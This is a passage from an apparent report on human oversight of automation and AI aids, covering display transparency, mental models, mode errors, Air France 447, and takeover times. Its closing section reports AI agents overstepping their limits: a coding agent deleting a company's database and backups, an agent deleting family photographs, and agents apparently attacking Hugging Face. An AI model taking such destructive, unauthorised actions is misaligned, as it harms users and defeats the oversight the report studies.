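Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that operators struggled to follow both the plant and the software, and that the separate displays drew their attention away from the plant. This is plausible, but the third experiment changed both the kind of automation and where the information appeared. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to show the same software's activity on separate screens for some crews and on the main plant display for others.

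### Is transparency a free lunch?

Christopher Wickens hopes that transparency can soften the lumberjack effect, in which more capable automation does more harm when it fails. In his presentation *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021), he considers two reasons why an operator might lose understanding. One is that she no longer works out the answer herself. The remedy is to give her back some of the work, which sacrifices part of the automation's benefit. The other is that she can't see what the automation is doing. In that case, a better display could restore her understanding without that sacrifice, a possibility Wickens calls a "free lunch".

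Fitri Trapsilawati tested an aid that recommended how to keep aircraft apart with 48 people who had experience of air traffic control. After working perfectly for several blocks of trials, the aid recommended a manoeuvre that would bring an aircraft too close to another. Half the participants had only the usual radar view from above, while the other half also had a side view showing the aircraft's altitudes and the recommended path.

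The side view improved performance slightly in routine operation and greatly at the first failure. It also raised SAGAT scores, whether or not the aid was fully reliable. Participants left the choice of manoeuvre to the same aid with and without the side view, so poor information had caused at least some of the difficulty.

The tests are less informative about whether showing an aid's reasoning helps. The side view mainly showed where the aircraft were, which would help even a controller who had no aid. Wickens includes a clear view of the raw data in his definition of transparency, which is reasonable because operators need those data to check advice. But this result does not show that a page of reasons for each recommendation would work as well.

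First failures are also hard to study because each person can be surprised only once. If 60% of one group and 85% of the other handled the failure in a hypothetical study with 24 people per group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 1 to 49 percentage points, so even a large benefit would be difficult to measure precisely.

A later review of 15 studies by Wickens and colleagues, cited by the National Academies, found significant support for transparency as a remedy for out-of-the-loop problems. However, the third nuclear experiment shows that transparency can have drawbacks. Wickens also acknowledged that the air traffic tests did not examine the failure of a less automated aid, and said the full experiment "remains to be done". A display also can't replace practice, so an operator who understands a failure perfectly may still be slow to correct it by hand.

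### When to show the recommendation

An operator who sees a recommendation before examining the problem may never look for alternatives. Layton, Smith and McCoy studied this in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (1994), with simulated flights that had to avoid bad weather. In one version of their software, people sketched routes and the computer worked out the details. In another, people set limits on the weather they would accept and the computer searched for a route. The third proposed a route at the start.

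People who were shown the computer's route at the start explored fewer alternatives and were more likely to choose a poor route if the computer had suggested it. A transparent display might not prevent this, because people tend to consider whether the suggested route is acceptable, and the reasons shown beside it support accepting it. By contrast, people who start with the weather map have to work out which routes are possible.

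One way to reduce overreliance on an AI is to ask for the person's judgement before showing its advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 people who made decisions about food with a simulated AI aid. Some had to decide before seeing the advice, and others had to wait for it or request it. These designs reduced people's reliance on wrong advice compared with showing the advice and an explanation immediately. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most.

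Asking people for their own answer before showing them the aid's can also make them too attached to their own. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI aid. Those who recorded a provisional answer first agreed with the aid less often, whether it was right or wrong, so they were no better at telling good advice from bad. When they disagreed with the aid, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion.

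Neither experiment involved a system that kept changing while people thought. With 16 minutes before Line 7 reaches its limit, the grid aid could highlight the line, show the loads and give the operator two minutes to choose an action before it showed its recommendation. With only three minutes left, it should show its recommendation at once. In the chemical plant experiment described earlier, people with an aid began to act minutes sooner than people without one, and a company would want to keep that advantage in an emergency.

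Experts also disagree about when to show operators an aid's reasoning. The National Academies report describes one view, that operators need it in real time because AI systems that learn may stop behaving as people expect. Another view is that operators in demanding situations have no attention to spare for it, so they should study it in training, briefings and reviews after the event. A sensible compromise is to display the aid's mode, data and forecast during the work and leave longer explanations of its logic for quieter times.

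### Using touch as well as sight

Designers can also convey information without adding to the screen. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compared screens alone, a vest that vibrated to show where a hazard was coming from, and the two together. The 18 participants, aged 24 to 35, monitored a simulated self-driving car or drone while up to three other vehicles converged on it. After each trial they rated their awareness on SART, using ten-point scales. The table gives the average scores.

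| Vehicle | Screens only | Vest only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 21.3 | 23.7 | 25.5 |
| Drone | 16.0 | 21.5 | 21.5 |

Across the two vehicles, SART scores were significantly higher when people wore the vest, with or without the screens, than when they had only the screens. Only the combination of vest and screens produced significantly higher ratings of understanding, one component of SART, than the screens alone. Workload did not differ significantly, but the study was too small to rule out a modest increase.

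Wang and colleagues conclude that vibration alone is enough for hazard awareness, but the evidence doesn't support so strong a claim. The SART score subtracts the demands on a person's attention, and people with the screens switched off had less to attend to. In the drone task, the score was 5.5 points higher with only the vest than with only the screens. Lower ratings of demand account for 3.3 of those points and higher ratings of understanding for 2.0, so much of the apparent gain in awareness reflects an easier task.

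Participants also reported the number, location and order of the hazards they had perceived, but the paper doesn't give the accuracy of these answers, which would have been a better measure of awareness than the ratings. The experiment also didn't test whether the vest would alert someone whose attention had wandered, because a sound signaled the hazard in every condition. Vibration may still be useful for an operator whose eyes are busy, especially for something as simple as a direction, but it would be a poor way to tell her that a calculation assumes the Eastgate breaker is closed.

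### How displays mislead operators

More information takes time to read. If the grid operator spends 30 seconds reading the reasons for each recommendation, 20 recommendations take ten minutes of her shift. In a storm that produces one recommendation a minute, reading the reasons would take half her time, just when the grid is changing fastest. Skraaning and colleagues warn that trying to reveal everything about advanced automation will almost certainly overload operators. The list of information requirements can help designers decide what to show. Anything that does not help her make a decision or check the aid can go on a page that she opens when she wants it.

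Displays can also create false confidence by making poor data easy to read. The radar map on the Royal Majesty looked as sharp after the GPS receiver lost the satellite signal as before. A designer could make a position fade or spread into a widening circle as the time since the last satellite fix grows. Officers would then see the uncertainty on the map they were already watching.

Language models make this problem worse because they can write a fluent justification for a wrong answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge whether a model's answers to general questions were correct. People overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its usual explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. They judged the answers more accurately when the explanations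 were reworded to reflect the model's internal confidence. The participants were not running a changing system, but an operator reading a paragraph of advice could make the same mistake and have less time to notice it.

Accurate confidence figures may not speed up decisions. The National Academies cite a 1990 study by Selcon in which people took longer to decide when the system's confidence in its recommendations was high, possibly because it is hard to choose between several highly rated options. Designers should therefore test how quickly and how well operators decide with the figures on the screen, as well as whether the figures are accurate.

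The third nuclear experiment suggests keeping information about the aid close to information about the system. The grid aid could use the operator's existing map, rather than a separate window, to mark the Northfield breaker, show the flows on Lines 7 and 9 before and after switching, and outline any breaker whose position it has assumed. She could then check the recommendation without looking away from the map.

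## Teaching the operator when the aid is likely to be wrong

A display can show the grid operator that a recommendation assumes the Eastgate breaker is closed, but this will make her suspicious only if she already knows that the aid can't recognise a stuck sensor. She needs a mental model of the aid to interpret the display.

A useful mental model starts with the aid's inputs, because the aid can't allow for anything it doesn't measure. The grid aid, for example, receives currents and breaker positions but not the locations of repair crews. The operator also has to know the aid's modes of behavior and what makes it switch between them. She should know the conditions in which it tends to fail and how updates change all of this, but she doesn't need to know the mathematics inside it.

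### Mode errors

A mode error is an action that would be right in one mode but is wrong in the current one, such as typing a password with caps lock on. Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied these errors among airline pilots who used a flight management system, the computer that guides an airliner along its route. In *Pilot Interaction with Cockpit Automation II* (1994), they tested 20 experienced pilots in a simulator. The pilots handled routine tasks well and had most of their difficulties in unusual situations with little time. Sarter and Woods traced these difficulties to gaps in the pilots' mental models and to poor awareness of the current mode.

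Their 1995 paper, *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, explained why the problem had grown. A simple device changes mode only when the user switches it, so the user can rely on memory. Cockpit automation also changes mode by itself, for instance when the aircraft reaches a selected altitude. A pilot can therefore be wrong about the mode without touching anything. To keep track of the mode, the pilot must watch the mode display and know in advance which events change it.

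On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 flew into high ground near Mont Sainte-Odile, close to Strasbourg, in darkness and cloud, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The crew may have confused descent angle with descent rate, which would have been a mode error.

Pilots of the A320 set the descent with a knob, and a button selected whether the number was an angle or a rate. In angle mode "−3.3" meant 3.3 degrees, while in rate mode "−33" meant 3,300 feet per minute, about how fast the aircraft was descending. A crew that wanted the angle but was in rate mode could have dialled in the right digits and got a descent of 3,300 feet per minute.

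The French commission of inquiry treated this as a hypothesis because it couldn't establish what the crew had done. The match between the planned angle and the actual rate makes a mode error plausible, and the crew might have forgotten to change the mode or tried and failed. But the commission also considered whether they had selected a wrong value, and it did not completely rule out a fault in the control panel.

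If the hypothesis is right, more teaching about the two modes might not have saved the aircraft. The pilots presumably knew that both existed but would have been wrong about which one was active, and the two numbers looked much alike. Airbus later changed the display to show descent rates with four digits. For the grid aid, the company should teach the operator what switches it from advice to automatic action, and likewise make the two modes look different on her screen.

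### Learning an error pattern

An operator who knows that her aid is right 95% of the time still doesn't know which recommendations to reject. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2019), Gagan Bansal, Besmira Nushi and colleagues studied how people learn this. Online workers played a game in which an AI system called Marvin judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective. Workers could accept Marvin's judgement, which earned them 4 cents if it was right and cost them 16 cents if it was wrong, or do the work themselves for no gain. At those stakes, accepting every judgement makes money only if Marvin is right more than 80% of the time, so workers had a strong reason to learn when it made mistakes.

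Marvin's errors depended on visible features of the objects, such as their colour and shape. Workers did better when the objects had fewer features, when a simple rule described the errors, and when Marvin was wrong every time the rule applied instead of only sometimes.

An operator can easily learn not to trust the aid just after someone has switched a breaker by hand. An operator would have much more trouble learning that the aid sometimes fails after manual switching on hot afternoons when Line 9 is above 70% of its limit. A company choosing between two aids might therefore do better with the slightly less accurate one if its errors are easier to predict.

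Learning was easier in the game than it would be in a control room because Marvin erred often and workers soon found out whether it had been right. The grid operator might see one failure in a month. If she rejects a recommendation and opens a different breaker, she may never learn whether the aid's choice would have worked. The company can't expect her to discover the pattern alone, so it should collect examples of the aid's failures from tests and from all its operators and teach the pattern directly.

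### When a better aid makes a worse team

Operators can also learn an error pattern that later changes. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal and colleagues used the same kind of game but replaced Marvin partway through with a more accurate version. The team of worker and AI still did worse when the new version made errors where workers had learned to trust the old one.

An invented update to the grid aid shows how this can happen. Of every 1,000 recommendations, 100 follow a manual switch. The old version is wrong in 40 of those and in 10 of the other 900, so it is 95% accurate. The operator has learned about this weakness, so after a manual switch she ignores the aid and works out the answer herself, making 5 mistakes in 100. She accepts the other 900 recommendations, including the 10 wrong ones, so she and the aid together make 15 mistakes.

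The software company then fixes the weakness. The new version is wrong in only 5 of the 100 cases after manual switching, but it is wrong in 25 of 60 cases when solar output changes quickly. It makes no other errors, so its accuracy rises to 97%. If the operator keeps her old habit, she still makes 5 mistakes after manual switching and accepts all 25 new errors.

| Version and habit | Wrong recommendations per 1,000 | Wrong actions per 1,000 |
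|---|---|---|
| Old aid; she works out the cases after manual switching | 50 | 15 |
| New aid; same habit | 30 | 30 |
| New aid; she works out the cases with fast solar changes | 30 | 8 |

In the last row, she makes mistakes in 3 of the 60 solar cases (5%) and accepts the aid's 5 errors after manual switching. The new aid could nearly halve the team's original error count, but until she learns the new pattern, it doubles that count.

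Bansal and colleagues proposed a score for this risk, which they called compatibility:

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right.

If the 25 new errors are all in cases that the old aid got right, and the new aid gets the rest of those cases right, the score is 925/950, or about 97%. The score is high even though the operator's mistakes doubled, because it treats all cases alike and the new errors fell where she had stopped checking.

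They also added a penalty to the training of updates for errors on cases that the old version had got right. In tests on data about reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital, developers could often make an update more compatible with only a small loss of accuracy. A buyer such as the grid company has a simpler option. Before installing the new version, it can run both versions on last year's records and show operators the cases where the recommendations differ. If those cases have something in common, operators need to be taught what it is.

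### What explanations can teach

An operator can also learn about an aid from explanations. *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations* (Sanneman and Shah, 2022) sorts explanations by Endsley's three levels of awareness, much as the SAT model sorts what a display shows. SAFE-AI's level 3 also includes explanations of what the system would do in a similar situation, or what would have to change for it to give a different answer.

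Sanneman and Shah present explanations at all three levels as support for situation awareness (SA), but some of the information stays useful longer than the rest. "The aid will open the Northfield breaker in two minutes" helps the operator now but is useless by the end of the hour. "The aid would have chosen another breaker if Line 9 had been above 80%" will still be true next month, unless someone updates the software. Reasons and what-if answers mostly stay useful in this way, but they take time to absorb. The National Academies committee expects explanations to affect decisions directly when there is enough time to review them. An operator with three minutes left has to rely on what she learned from earlier explanations.

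One explanation rarely teaches the operator enough to tell when the aid is likely to be wrong. Sanneman and Shah point out that knowing the reason for a single decision doesn't necessarily let a person predict other decisions. "Line 7 is near its limit and Line 9 has room" may be a good reason for today's recommendation, but the operator can't learn from it how the aid handles old measurements. To learn that, she needs examples from different conditions, including some in which the aid was wrong.

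The form of an explanation matters too. Lin, Alikhani and Cheon (2025) compared six explanations that used different contrasts and selected different information. The contrastive ones, which say why the system chose one option over another, were not generally the easiest to understand or the best liked. Researchers had recommended them because people who ask why something happened often have an alternative in mind.

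Sanneman and Shah suggest testing explanations with SAGAT-style questions about the AI system. For example, a tester could ask a grid operator whether the system's recommendation would change if the Eastgate breaker were open. The tester would learn more about her mental model from her answer than from her rating of the explanation's clarity.

Two recent experiments tested explanations on tasks closer to an operator's. In *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2026), people diagnosed simulated spacecraft faults with an AI agent called Daphne. Daphne described in words how likely each diagnosis was in one session, and gave numbers and detailed justifications in the other. People did worse when the diagnosis was uncertain, and the fuller explanations helped most in those cases. Since the fuller version added both numbers and reasons, the result doesn't show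 which of them helped. It also doesn't show that people learned anything lasting about Daphne, because the explanations were on the screen while they worked. Researchers would have to remove the explanations to see whether people could still tell when to doubt the diagnosis.

Dutta and colleagues measured performance, trust, reliance, satisfaction and confidence, but not SA. In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human-Autonomy Teaming Task*, Boyer, Robinson and colleagues (2026) compared types of explanation in a simulator of a changing spaceflight task. They measured SA as well as performance, workload, trust and preference. Measuring both SA and preference lets researchers check whether the explanations people prefer also keep them informed.

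An operator's experience seems to affect whether explanations are worth the attention they take. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, heat maps that explained an AI system's output were associated with lower workload, and less experienced users reported a greater effect. Some experienced controllers preferred the system without explanations. The researchers thought these controllers might be reluctant to engage with something that disrupted their routine. Experienced controllers may also have had less to gain from the explanations.

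Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, found a sharper difference when people worked alongside an AI teammate. Novices benefited from explanations that increased their SA, though the extra information could also burden them. Experts performed worse with the explanations, apparently because the attention needed to read them outweighed their benefit. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a review, covered 20 papers on explanations and also reported mixed results. Several studies found more trust and reliance, though more reliance is an improvement only if the AI is right. Others found higher mental load or slower work, particularly when people received several kinds of explanation at once.

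Explanations take less of an operator's attention in training than during live operation. An instructor could replay a past case and ask the operator to predict the aid's recommendation before showing her the actual one and the aid's reasons for it. The instructor would learn from the operator's wrong predictions which parts of her mental model to correct.

### Aids that use language models

Suppose the company adds a language model, a program that generates text in reply to almost any request, to answer operators' questions and write switching plans. The older aid chose from a fixed set of breakers, so it could be wrong in only a limited number of ways. A written plan can leave out a step, misstate a limit or cite a rule that doesn't exist. The model may also answer the same question differently when the operator rewords it. These errors are neither simple nor consistent, unlike the ones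 Bansal's workers learned best from.

Steyvers and colleagues found false confidence in readers of long explanations. This confidence also hinders learning, because an operator who judges a plan by how well it reads will learn very little about when the model fails.

A model's behaviour can also change without the operator knowing. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared versions of the same commercial models. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June, about what guessing would achieve. They attributed part of the fall to the June version being less reliable at following an instruction to reason step by step. Those versions are long out of date, but a supplier that can replace the model behind an unchanged screen could still make the operator's mental model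 wrong. The National Academies committee raised a similar concern about AI systems that learn during use, which would make it much harder for operators to keep their mental models up to date.

The company can make such an aid easier to learn by limiting what it does. The model could explain switching plans while ordinary software calculates the flows and checks every limit. The company could also insist on a fixed version and test any replacement on the same few hundred questions before operators see it. These measures would not make the model's errors follow a simple pattern, but they would reduce the number of ways an error could reach the grid.

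### Confidence and defect detection in coding

Programmers who supervise AI coding agents already work with fluent, open-ended output. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied 36 people aged 19 to 35, who each completed six short Python tasks with an agent. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks, code with a defect that made the supplied checks fail in two, and code with a silent defect, which passed the checks, in the other two. The researchers had told all participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

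People fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. After 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round of three tasks, average confidence was 4.30 when people had fixed the silent defect and 4.12 when they had not, so confidence was almost useless for telling whether they had fixed it.

In 65 of the 71 failures, people did more than run the supplied checks, but in 23 cases the extra checking was general, such as running the example again or asking the agent to check its own code. One task required a running total of a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example would not necessarily expose this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

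In 35 cases, people produced evidence that exposed the defect. In five of those, they looked at the evidence but didn't understand what it meant, much as the second officer of the Royal Majesty didn't when he heard about the red lights. In the other 30, they recognised the defect, but in four of those they failed to fix it.

Knowledge of programming helped more than experience with AI agents. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with agents made no detectable difference, possibly because using agents often doesn't teach people where the agents fail, especially when the failures are silent.

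Detection improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after people had seen the results of their first three tasks. Their checks were better targeted, though no more frequent. The feedback may have taught them when the aid was likely to be wrong, but practice could also explain the improvement, because nobody did the second round without feedback. Average confidence barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09.

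A visible failure may also briefly make people more careful. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

People fixed the defect in 75% of cases on the refund task and in 8% on another, so the overall detection rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted.

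For a control room, the study gives good reason to distrust both an operator's confidence and a log that shows only that she checked something. Its results can't be used to estimate how often she would miss an error. A third of the tasks contained a silent defect, far more than anyone would accept from a grid aid, which should have made participants more suspicious than an operator would be. But licensed operators know their systems much better than most participants knew Python. The code also stayed the same while people examined it, so the study didn't test how well people keep track of a changing system.

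### Looking away from the task to the advice

Oveisi and Manjunatha (2026), in *LLM-Mediated Human-AI Interaction in Search and Rescue*, used a task closer to operating a changing system. Thirteen people from Oklahoma State University searched a computer-generated set of rooms for victims whose health was declining. Each person did three 15-minute trials, two with a language model and one without. In the assisted trials, pressing a key brought up written directions from the model and showed the victims' health for five seconds.

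With the model, people scored more points and rescued more victims per step, but they did not rescue significantly more victims in total. They also spent less of their viewing time on the rooms and more on the chat window. The share spent on the rooms fell by an estimated 18 or so percentage points among "novices" and about 7 among "experts".

Oveisi and Manjunatha conclude that the experts kept a "verification loop", comparing the model's advice with what they could see, while the novices relied on the advice more passively. The eye movements fit that account but don't establish it, because someone who keeps looking at the rooms may be checking the advice or just looking for the next door. The researchers did not measure SA or give deliberately wrong advice to see who was checking it.

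The "experts" in this study were people who scored higher on tests of tracking moving objects and finding a shape among similar ones, and they had no particular experience of rescue work. The finding therefore doesn't show that an experienced grid operator would check an aid more than a new operator would. With 13 people split into two groups, even the difference between these groups is uncertain.

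The gain in points is also hard to interpret, because the same key showed people both the model's directions and otherwise hidden health information. A plain display of the victims' health might have helped just as much. Victims lost health only when the player moved, so players could stop and read without making anyone worse. An operator who looks away from the grid to read a paragraph of advice can't pause it, so the 11-point difference between the two groups could matter more to her than it did to the players.

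## Returning control to the operator in an emergency

An operator who knows when to doubt an aid still needs time to take over from it. She has to notice the failure, rebuild her situation model, choose an action and carry it out, all while the system keeps changing.

### Four steps and what delays them

Operators take longest to notice a failure when it gives no clear signal, as on the Royal Majesty. A loud alarm can cut that time to a second or two, but it may draw their attention to a side effect instead of the failure.

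The time an operator needs to rebuild her situation model depends on how much has changed since she last followed the system closely. If the grid aid has opened three breakers in the past ten minutes, she has to find out which ones and where the power now flows. Several alarms at once slow her down further, because she must work out whether they share a cause.

Choosing an action is slow when no procedure seems to fit, or when the operator can't tell which of several applies. Carrying it out can also be slow, because she may have to find the right screen or telephone a substation, she may be out of practice, and the equipment needs time to respond.

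The steps overlap, and operators are often physically ready to act before they understand the situation. A driver can put his hands back on the wheel while still working out what is in front of him. A hand on the controls shows that someone has noticed something and is able to act, but it doesn't show whether that person understands what is happening. The crew of an Air France airliner, for example, took the controls at once but never understood the situation.

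### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Searchers recovered its flight recorders from the seabed 23 months later. This account comes from the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, the French air accident investigation authority.

The captain had gone to rest at about 02:00 (UTC), leaving two copilots in the cockpit. The one in the right-hand seat was flying and the other was monitoring. The autopilot was holding the aircraft at about 35,000 feet, and the autothrust was controlling the engines. Then ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed from the pressure of the oncoming air.

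When the measured speeds no longer matched, the autopilot and autothrust disconnected. The flight computers also switched from "normal law", which prevents the pilot from stalling the aircraft, to "alternate law", which does not. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover.

| Time | The aircraft and its displays | The crew |
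|---|---|---|
| 02:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects, then the autothrust. The speed on the left display drops from about 275 knots to 60. The stall warning sounds briefly, twice. | The pilot flying says "I have the controls" and raises the nose. |
| 02:10:16 | The aircraft is starting to climb steeply. | The monitoring pilot says "we've lost the speeds". He reads out warning messages in no clear order, then notices the climb and asks his colleague several times to descend. |
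| 02:10:36 | The left display shows a valid speed again, 223 knots. The aircraft is at about 37,000 feet. | The pilot flying has lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb. |
| 02:10:51 | The stall warning starts again and sounds for 54 seconds. | The monitoring pilot is calling the captain. The pilot flying sets maximum thrust and raises the nose. |
| About 02:11:06 | All the displayed speeds agree, at 185 knots. The aircraft peaks at about 38,000 feet. | The pilot flying keeps raising the nose. |
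| 02:11:37 | The aircraft is rolling to the left. | The monitoring pilot takes control. The pilot flying takes it back almost at once, without saying so. |
| 02:11:42 | The aircraft is soon falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. The speeds become invalid and the stall warning stops. | The captain returns. |
| 02:12:02 | No valid speeds are available. | The pilot flying says "I have no more displays". About 15 seconds later he lowers the nose, and the stall warning starts again. |
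| 02:14:28 | The recording ends, with the nose 16 degrees up. | |

The crew noticed immediately that the autopilot had disconnected, but eleven seconds passed before either copilot mentioned the speeds, and by then the nose was well up. The second stall warning began 46 seconds after the disconnection. Neither copilot referred to it, and nothing the captain said after his return suggested that he had recognised the stall.

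The displays gave the pilots little help. The computers had detected that the speeds disagreed, but the warning screen didn't show this. It listed the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot, and gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which could suggest that flying too fast was the main danger. Another alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the second stall warning. The flight director, a pair of green bars that guide the pilot's steering, disappeared and came back by itself. When the stall warning resumed, the bars were directing the pilot to climb slightly.

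The stall warning became misleading. It depended on the measured angle between the wing and the airflow, and the computers rejected that measurement whenever the measured speed was below 60 knots, so the warning went silent deep in the stall. When the pilot flying correctly lowered the nose, the measurements became valid and the warning sounded again. BEA found that at least twice he appeared to respond by raising the nose, which silenced it.

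### What the investigators established

The recorders show the control movements, the warnings, the crew's words and most of the displayed speeds, but not the speed displayed to the pilot flying or what he believed. BEA gives several possible reasons why he kept raising the nose, including surprise, an earlier wish to climb out of the cloud, and a fear of flying too fast. The last has some direct support because he later said "I have the impression we have speed" and moved the thrust levers to idle.

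The investigators also found that the copilots had never practised flying by hand at high altitude or the procedure for unreliable airspeed at that height. This crew's first reactions were similar to those of other crews. In earlier cases of lost airspeed that BEA studied, crews had not carried out the emergency manoeuvre for lost airspeed, and almost all of those who heard a stall warning thought it was irrelevant.

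Others have since used the accident as an example of pilots depending too much on automation. William Langewiesche's magazine article *The Human Factor* (2014), for instance, argues that automation leaves ordinary pilots less able to cope with a rare crisis. This agrees with Bainbridge's argument about fading skill and may be true, but BEA does not list dependence on automation as a cause. Pilots who have never practised a skill can't have lost it through disuse. The crews in the earlier incidents also flew similarly automated aircraft, yet stayed close to their flight paths. To show that dependence made the difference, researchers would have to compare pilots who often fly by hand with pilots who rarely do.

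Before the failure, the copilots had discussed the turbulence ahead, warned the cabin crew and turned 12 degrees to the left, probably to avoid bad weather. They were following the flight, though not in the detail they needed to fly it by hand.

More broadly, BEA concluded that designers and regulators had expected crews to steady the aircraft first and then diagnose the fault, but on this flight the two tasks interfered with each other. The monitoring pilot had to interrupt his diagnosis to deal with the climb, and without a diagnosis neither pilot knew which instruments to trust. A real takeover is therefore less orderly than a list of four steps, because someone has to keep the system safe before anyone understands the problem.

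### How quickly drivers take over

Driving simulators let researchers study far more takeovers than accident investigations do. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies in which people had to resume driving, nearly all of them in simulators. Takeover time ran from the critical event, or the car's request to take over, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button.

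Comparing conditions within each experiment, looking for patterns across experiments, and combining both in one statistical model all gave the same main results. Drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when they had already been through a takeover in the experiment, and when the request came as a sound or vibration and not only as a visual signal. They took longer if they had been holding a device or doing a visual task. Age had no consistent effect.

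Takeover times vary widely. In one experiment that Zhang and colleagues describe, people braked for a bright red stop sign after an average of 0.87 seconds. In another, drivers given a 60-second countdown took over after an average of 19.8 seconds. In an earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton, average takeover times also rose with the time available, from 1.14 seconds when drivers had 3 seconds to 3.04 seconds when they had 7.

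Drivers who take longer to take over are not necessarily less able, because many of them use the extra time. Radlmayr and Bengler reviewed eleven studies and found that drivers given more time took over later but did it better. The two researchers judged anything under 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver. In another review, Walch and colleagues suggested that 10 seconds was adequate, but noted that this depended on the driver and the traffic.

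A designer deciding how long to give drivers also has to look beyond the average. Martens and Zhang (2020) present the same meta-analysis in *Transition from automated to manual driving* and point out that individuals could have been much slower than the averages, and that collisions come from these outliers. In the countdown experiment, the standard deviation was 9.3 seconds, so a driver two standard deviations slower than average would have needed about 38 seconds. Martens and Zhang also stress that the analysis measured how quickly people took over, not how well.

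An operator taking back control needs longer to understand the situation than to make the first movement. In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (2017), Lu, Coster and de Winter showed 34 people animated clips of motorway traffic lasting from 1 to 20 seconds. After each clip, they placed the surrounding cars on a plan of the road and judged the cars' relative speeds. Their placement of the cars improved with clip length up to about 7 to 12 seconds, while their speed judgements were still improving at 20 seconds.

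These people were watching the screen from the start and had nothing else to do, so a driver looking up from a phone might need longer. But how much a driver needs to understand depends on the decision. Braking for a stationary car doesn't require knowing the speed of every nearby car, while changing lanes does require knowing the relative speeds, which took people the longest to judge.

Drivers can take even longer to regain steady control. In *Transition to manual* (2014), Merat and colleagues found that drivers in a simulator took 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering after the automation switched off. They did better when it switched off at regular, predictable intervals than when it switched off because they had been looking away.

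Later work has not found an easy way to shorten the process. A meta-analysis of 51 experiments by Weaver and DeLucia (2022) confirmed that drivers take over less well when they are doing another task, especially one that uses the same senses and movements as driving. It found only weak evidence that shorter time limits also make takeovers worse. The extra information that the systems studied gave drivers during the takeover had no detectable effect.

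### A budget for the grid operator

Suppose the grid aid has been switching breakers by itself when it loses contact with several substations and hands control back to the operator. The current on Line 7 is 2 amperes below the level at which protective equipment will disconnect the line, and it is rising by 3 amperes a minute, so she has 40 seconds to act. If the line disconnects, its power will shift to other lines and may overload them.

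| Step | Time needed (seconds) | Time elapsed (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the handover | 10 | 10 |
| Rebuild her situation model | 25 | 35 |
| Choose an action | 15 | 50 |
| Carry it out | 10 | 60 |

Line 7 disconnects five seconds after she starts choosing an action. She may well have pressed the "take control" button after 12 seconds. The software's log would then record a successful takeover with 28 seconds to spare, and her takeover time would be 12 seconds by the definition used in the driving studies. But she would not have understood the state of the grid until 35 seconds had passed.

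A warning 30 seconds earlier would give her 70 seconds, so she would finish with 10 to spare. But the figures in the table are averages. Suppose the four steps vary independently, with standard deviations of 4, 10, 6 and 3 seconds. The standard deviation of the total is then

√(4² + 10² + 6² + 3²) ≈ 12.7 seconds.

If the total follows a normal distribution, she will still be late about one time in five. To reduce that to one time in a hundred, she would need about 90 seconds, so the warning would have to come 50 seconds earlier than the original handover. Even this estimate is optimistic, because an operator who is tired or confused will probably be slow at every step.

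### When an AI agent leaves no time

An AI agent can finish an irreversible action before a person has completed even the first step of taking back control. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that deleted a company's live database and its backups in roughly nine seconds, which is less time than a grid operator would need to notice a handover.

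Wang and colleagues analysed 695 incidents from two public collections. They sorted the failures into 12 types and recorded whether a person took part in each of the agent's contributions (low autonomy) or the agent worked alone between check-ins (high autonomy). All 12 types occurred at both levels. They argue that what people can see, stop and undo depends on both the model and the agent's configuration, including how much the agent does between check-ins, what it has permission to change and whether anyone must approve an action first.

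Some users could not see what the agent was doing. One person asked an agent to tidy a computer's desktop and couldn't tell which files it was removing until it had removed a folder with about 15 years of family photographs. The company that runs the agents can also fail to recognise failures. According to OpenAI's incident report of August 2026, the company did not find out until 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the 11 to 13 July attack on the AI platform Hugging Face.

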